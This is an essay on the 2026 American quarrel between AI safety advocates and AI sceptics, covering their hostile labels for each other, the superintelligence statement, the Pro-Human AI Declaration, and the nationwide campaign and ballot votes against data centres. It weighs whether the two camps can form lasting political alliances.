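On 14 September 2026, two left-leaning American publications ran essays about the same week's news with opposing headlines. The Nation ran Futrelle's "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers", and The Intercept ran *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). Editors often write headlines, so these may not be the writers' own words. But before reaching an argument, readers see sceptics compared to people who reject climate science ("deniers") and safety advocates compared to street preachers ("doomsaying").

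People notice the labels others give them more than the labels they give others. Bender objected to the word "denialism" in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter less than six weeks after the newsletter ran a headline saying that Bernie Sanders had fallen for "Doomer Gloom".

"Doomer" is not always an insult. In a LessWrong discussion of the word, one participant said they had friends who used it without much intent to mock, and knew of at least one AI pessimist who had used it too. The same participant also found plainly hostile uses on Twitter. Counting how often the word appears would therefore overstate hostility unless someone read each use. None of the news studies attempted such a count.

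The accusations behind the labels are easier to count on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Koçak and colleagues extracted arguments about extinction from eight years of its interviews. Six speakers said that complacency and denial were holding back safety work. Only one said that predictions of doom resembled a religion, one attributed them to men's anxiety about status, and one said that talk of superintelligence obscured present harms. That last accusation is very common in left-wing magazines. The podcast's guests are mostly scientists and company founders, and listeners who knew the dispute only from the show would think that the accusations ran mainly in one direction.

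Labels like "doomer" and "denier" also combine several questions into one. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) modelled the topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three debates: whether AI's abilities are designed or emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Bender and a safety advocate would disagree about the second and might agree about the third, but the labels reflect only the disagreement.

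### Why online hostility may overstate the division

The Reddit communities devoted to the dispute over AI accounted for 19% of the posts that Zhang and colleagues labelled, but 62% of the toxic ones. Someone who regularly reads r/antiai or r/DefendingAIArt will get a poor idea of how people talk about AI on Reddit as a whole, let alone offline. The study also counted posts, not people, so a few users could have written many of the toxic ones. And if a toxic post is one that makes people want to leave, the more easygoing members will tend to leave first.

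Some of the hostility may also be organised. After Coxon's resignation, a number of accounts on X began accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were behind much of the promotion of these attacks, but concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI. If Johnston is right, the attacks are better evidence of who wants AI left unregulated than of what sceptics think of safety advocates, since critics of the industry such as Bender want more regulation.

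Most of the public has little reason to join either side because so many people share worries with both. None of the subreddits in the study is meant for these people.

But a dispute among a few hundred people can matter even if the public ignores it. The 740 accounts on X were chosen for their influence over the discussion of AI, and people with that kind of influence write open letters, decide who they are willing to sign them with, and advise politicians.

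## Where the two sides have campaigned together

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has since organised two broader statements about AI. Several industry critics signed the second, but the best-known sceptics did not. A third campaign, against data centres, has reached far more people, most of whom probably belong to neither side.

### The statement against superintelligence

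In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed by November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

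*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Max Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, but they would not.

The signatories interpreted the prohibition in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

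A capability sceptic would give up almost nothing under the prohibition, since it forbids something they think nobody can build. But signing the statement would mean treating superintelligence as a real prospect, and Emily Bender expects that it will never exist. She and Alex Hanna discussed the statement on their podcast within days. In *Drag It All To Hell* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), Bender guessed that the people behind the statement felt neglected by the media and "needed some attention". She offered no argument against the prohibition itself.

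### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026 about 90 political and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including progressive organisers, Trump supporters, clergy, union representatives and AI safety advocates. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy, which draws on reporting by The Verge. The meeting's organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

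The group approved a text that the institute published in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It contains 33 principles under five headings.

| Heading | Main demands |
|---|---|
| **Keeping humans in charge** | No superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| **Avoiding concentration of power** | No AI monopolies or bailouts; widely shared gains |
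| **Protecting the human experience** | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health before release; labels on AI-generated content; no addictive designs |
| **Human agency and liberty** | No legal personhood for AI; control over personal data |
| **Responsibility of companies** | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

The supporters Hardin (2026) names in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, and Progressive Democrats of America also signed. Bannon is on the same list as Ralph Nader, the left-wing consumer campaigner.

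Several industry critics signed too, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, and Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for artists whose work AI companies use without permission. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity also signed, despite her complaints about the safety groups. Anyone could add their name, and a school bus driver and a seventh-grader did, so the unions and churches on the list are a better guide to the coalition than the number of signatures.

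Only a handful of the 33 principles, such as those on superintelligence and self-improving systems, concern AI far more powerful than today's, so a union could sign because it supports the others. Some of these others address sceptics' complaints by requiring companies to describe their products' abilities honestly and forbidding them to use AI as a "liability shield".

The signatories seem to have reached agreement partly by leaving out what they would have fought over. No principle mentions bias or discrimination, which are central to AI ethics, or the electricity and water that data centres use, and none would require paying artists for training data. Progressives and conservatives would probably have quarrelled about bias, since they tend to have different victims in mind, and some unions want more data centres.

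The institute also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, recruited through web panels. It found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 72% wanted companies held legally responsible for harm. An organiser's own poll is weak evidence of how popular its demands are, but the small differences are consistent with what independent pollsters find when people can endorse each worry separately.

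### Why the best-known sceptics stayed away

Gary Marcus, Timnit Gebru, Arvind Narayanan and Bender are not on a May 2026 copy of the declaration's list of signatories. Someone may be missing because nobody asked them or because they dislike open letters. Bender and Hanna, at least, have explained why they distrust the alliance.

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of AI's "existential threat". Tegmark, one of the speakers, welcomed what he jokingly called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the event and criticised it in detail with their guest, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University.

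Maréchal's main objection was the one Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had made to the pause letter, that blaming AI itself excuses the companies. She also thought progressives in Washington were mistakenly treating effective altruists as friends because both were quarrelling with the technology industry's right wing. Effective altruists are also spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, she said, which makes the mistake easier to make. Hanna suspected that people like Tegmark would not object to the companies' power if the companies gave up on superintelligence.

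The declaration partly addresses Hanna's concerns, because one of its five headings is about concentrated power and another is about holding named people, including executives, responsible for harm. But endorsing principles takes little effort, so what the institute does with its money and time is a better test. It planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states, and in March it began working with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. The Florida work addresses a present harm, but it may not impress Maréchal, who thinks the most important problem is the technology industry's part in dismantling American democracy, and who would have trouble accepting an alliance with Bannon on any terms.

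Sanders is the sceptics' best example of what they fear. Maréchal admired a press conference he held with leaders of nurses', teachers' and flight attendants' unions, apart from a few "doomer shibboleths" in his opening remarks. A few weeks later, she was dismayed to see him put extinction first. His record on labour rights does now lend credibility to extinction warnings. But he has also proposed a robot tax and a pause on data centres, so there is little sign that he has neglected workers as a result.

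### The rise of opposition to data centres

Few Americans had heard of data centres two years ago. By June 2026, more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned ones, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Better Future Media reports in *A nationwide movement against AI data centers is starting to win* that communities blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

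Polls differ on how widespread opposition to data centres is. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Better Future Media cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 70% would oppose one in their community, and Common Dreams cites an August survey in which three-quarters were opposed. But Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a June poll of nearly 7,000 people in which 38% would support one near their home and 34% would oppose it.

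Milltown Partners, which advises AI laboratories, ran the June poll. About 28% of its respondents took neither side. Even if all of them had opposed a local data centre, total opposition would have been 62%, below Gallup's figure, so the wording or the sample must also have differed. The best evidence of a real rise is the Annenberg survey, in which a single pollster measured a 12-point increase in opposition over a few months.

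Milltown's poll also suggests that some of the opposition has little to do with living near a data centre. Of those polled, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres, 15 points more than would oppose one near home, so at least 15% wanted a pause without objecting to one near them. Axios concludes that data centres have become a stand-in for anger about AI in general. It also reports that only a small fraction of opponents live near one, but that is weaker evidence, because few people do.

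Politicians responded quickly. By the middle of the year, legislators in at least 14 states had introduced bills to freeze data center construction, and more than a hundred communities had passed moratoria. Those counts come from the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, an opinion piece that calls the movement a moral panic. Seattle adopted a temporary ban, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026). In Monterey Park, a California city of 60,000, early results in June suggested that voters would easily pass a permanent ban, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

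On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77% of people voting on the measures sided against data centres.

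That 77% can't be generalized to the whole country, because citizens rather than officials put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and they could do so only where many people were already angry. Still, the industry's allies had spent millions of dollars on the elections, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, finds that they gained little from it.

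### One ban, several reasons

Hardly any of the reported reasons for these votes concern what AI can do. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. He also sees it as an old injustice that companies choose Black neighbourhoods for polluting buildings. Spotlight PA found that motives in local fights included light pollution, greenhouse gases and existential fears about AI.

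People with opposite views of AI can vote the same way on a data centre. A safety advocate may oppose it because companies need computing power to train more dangerous models. A capability sceptic may oppose it because they expect the AI bubble to burst and leave the town with a useless building. Bender and Hanna have pointed to a report that data centre equipment lasts three to five years, not ten as people had assumed.

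The two sides agree only while the choice is between approving and rejecting the project. They would stop agreeing if the developer offered to generate its own clean power and recycle its water, or to build in another state instead.

| Opponent | Main objection | Would clean power and recycled water help? | Would moving to another state help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local farmer** | Water, land and bills | Mostly | Yes |
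| **Capability sceptic** | Public subsidies for a bubble | Partly | Only for this town |
| **Industry critic** | Pollution and company power | Partly | No |
| **Safety advocate** | Computing power for dangerous models | No | No |

*Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranching communities joining left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex, an environmental group challenged the state's well permits. A water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, running for county office as a Republican, also spoke up for farmers' water rights.

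Unions are divided over data centres. The building trades unions have members working on a huge number of these projects, and their national leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. These unions lobby for data centres in Congress and statehouses, and their members often answer complaints at town meetings, which the companies' executives rarely attend. A teacher and an electrician may both belong to AFL-CIO unions and want limits on AI at work, but only the electrician would lose a job under a moratorium. That may be one reason the declaration leaves out data centres.

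Some on the left also object to blocking construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls it a tempting shortcut that borrows the methods of "not in my backyard" politics, and argues that building democratic oversight of how AI develops is harder but more important.

### The argument over alliances

In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which opens its argument that safety advocates need allies with that turnout.

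Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the campaign group Humans First, says that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but talk of extinction will not. He thinks these worries all come from the same problem, which is that an unaccountable set of investors and executives is gathering enormous power. If he is right, industry critics and safety advocates already have the same opponent. McCoy expects Congress to listen to whichever organised groups show up.

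John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction and thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Andrew Ng complains about this kind of tactic. Popular campaigning also risks inflammatory statements. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

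Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building any mass movement. He fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause" that takes up everyone else's complaints and loses sight of its own. He argues that data centre moratoria can mobilise people without being good policy. In his view, the safety movement's strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular campaign could squander both.

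Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the two sides cannot even agree on how much water data centres use. He expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any broad alliance. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts like him underestimate the public. But she concedes that the climate movement holds together despite its quarrels because its members share the goal of limiting global warming, and she isn't sure that AI's critics could agree on a similar goal.

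Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says his group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions. Allies who agree on an exact measure do not need to agree on why they want it. But a vague measure can lead to disputes. Russell and a supporter of a permanent ban, for example, could both sign the statement on superintelligence and then disagree about what they had asked for.

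The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, has some of the same trouble. It would stop data center construction until Congress passes a law dealing with AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill is exact about the pause but not about the condition for ending it. In the announcement, Ocasio-Cortez speaks of "the existential harm AI poses to our society", which a safety advocate can take to mean extinction and a union member the end of decent work (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

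Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) said the bill was never likely to pass. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* attributes its lack of progress partly to fear of losing ground to China, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the alliance behind it was sound.

### A ban that passed and a pause that failed

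On 3 November, voters in Pataskala, Ohio, added a ban on large data centres to the city's charter. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, had helped Pataskala and nine other Ohio cities and villages propose such amendments. All ten passed, and Ruddock lists Pataskala among the places where support reached about 70% or more.

A Maine bill, LD 307, would have paused construction of large data centres across the state until November 2027 and set up a council to evaluate new proposals, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). It would have been the first statewide pause in the country. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in April, but the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it.

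The result in Pataskala supports half of McCoy's case, because present worries did bring out a large majority across party lines. But McCoy and Sherman also expect those worries to lead people to worry about losing control of AI, and a ban in a city charter doesn't show that this happens. One ban also doesn't slow AI down much, because the developer can build elsewhere. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026. The $130 billion of projects blocked or delayed early in the year is less than a fifth of that, and some of those projects will go ahead later.

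The allies stayed together in both Pataskala and Maine, contrary to Leicht's fear. Pataskala's voters had nothing left to dispute, because a ban on large data centres means the same thing to everyone who votes for it. In Maine, supporters stayed united through votes in both chambers but lost to a veto. The sceptics' fear did not come true either, because people could support a charter amendment or a planning council without believing in superintelligence. That fear applies better to the two declarations and to Sanders's speeches, where people are also asked to endorse warnings about losing control of AI.

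The two sides may find it harder to stay united in Maine. The incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause on data centre construction. If she signs a bill like LD 307, the bill's council will have to decide which data centres Maine should allow and on what terms. A farmer who wants the water protected could accept terms that a safety advocate would think worthless.
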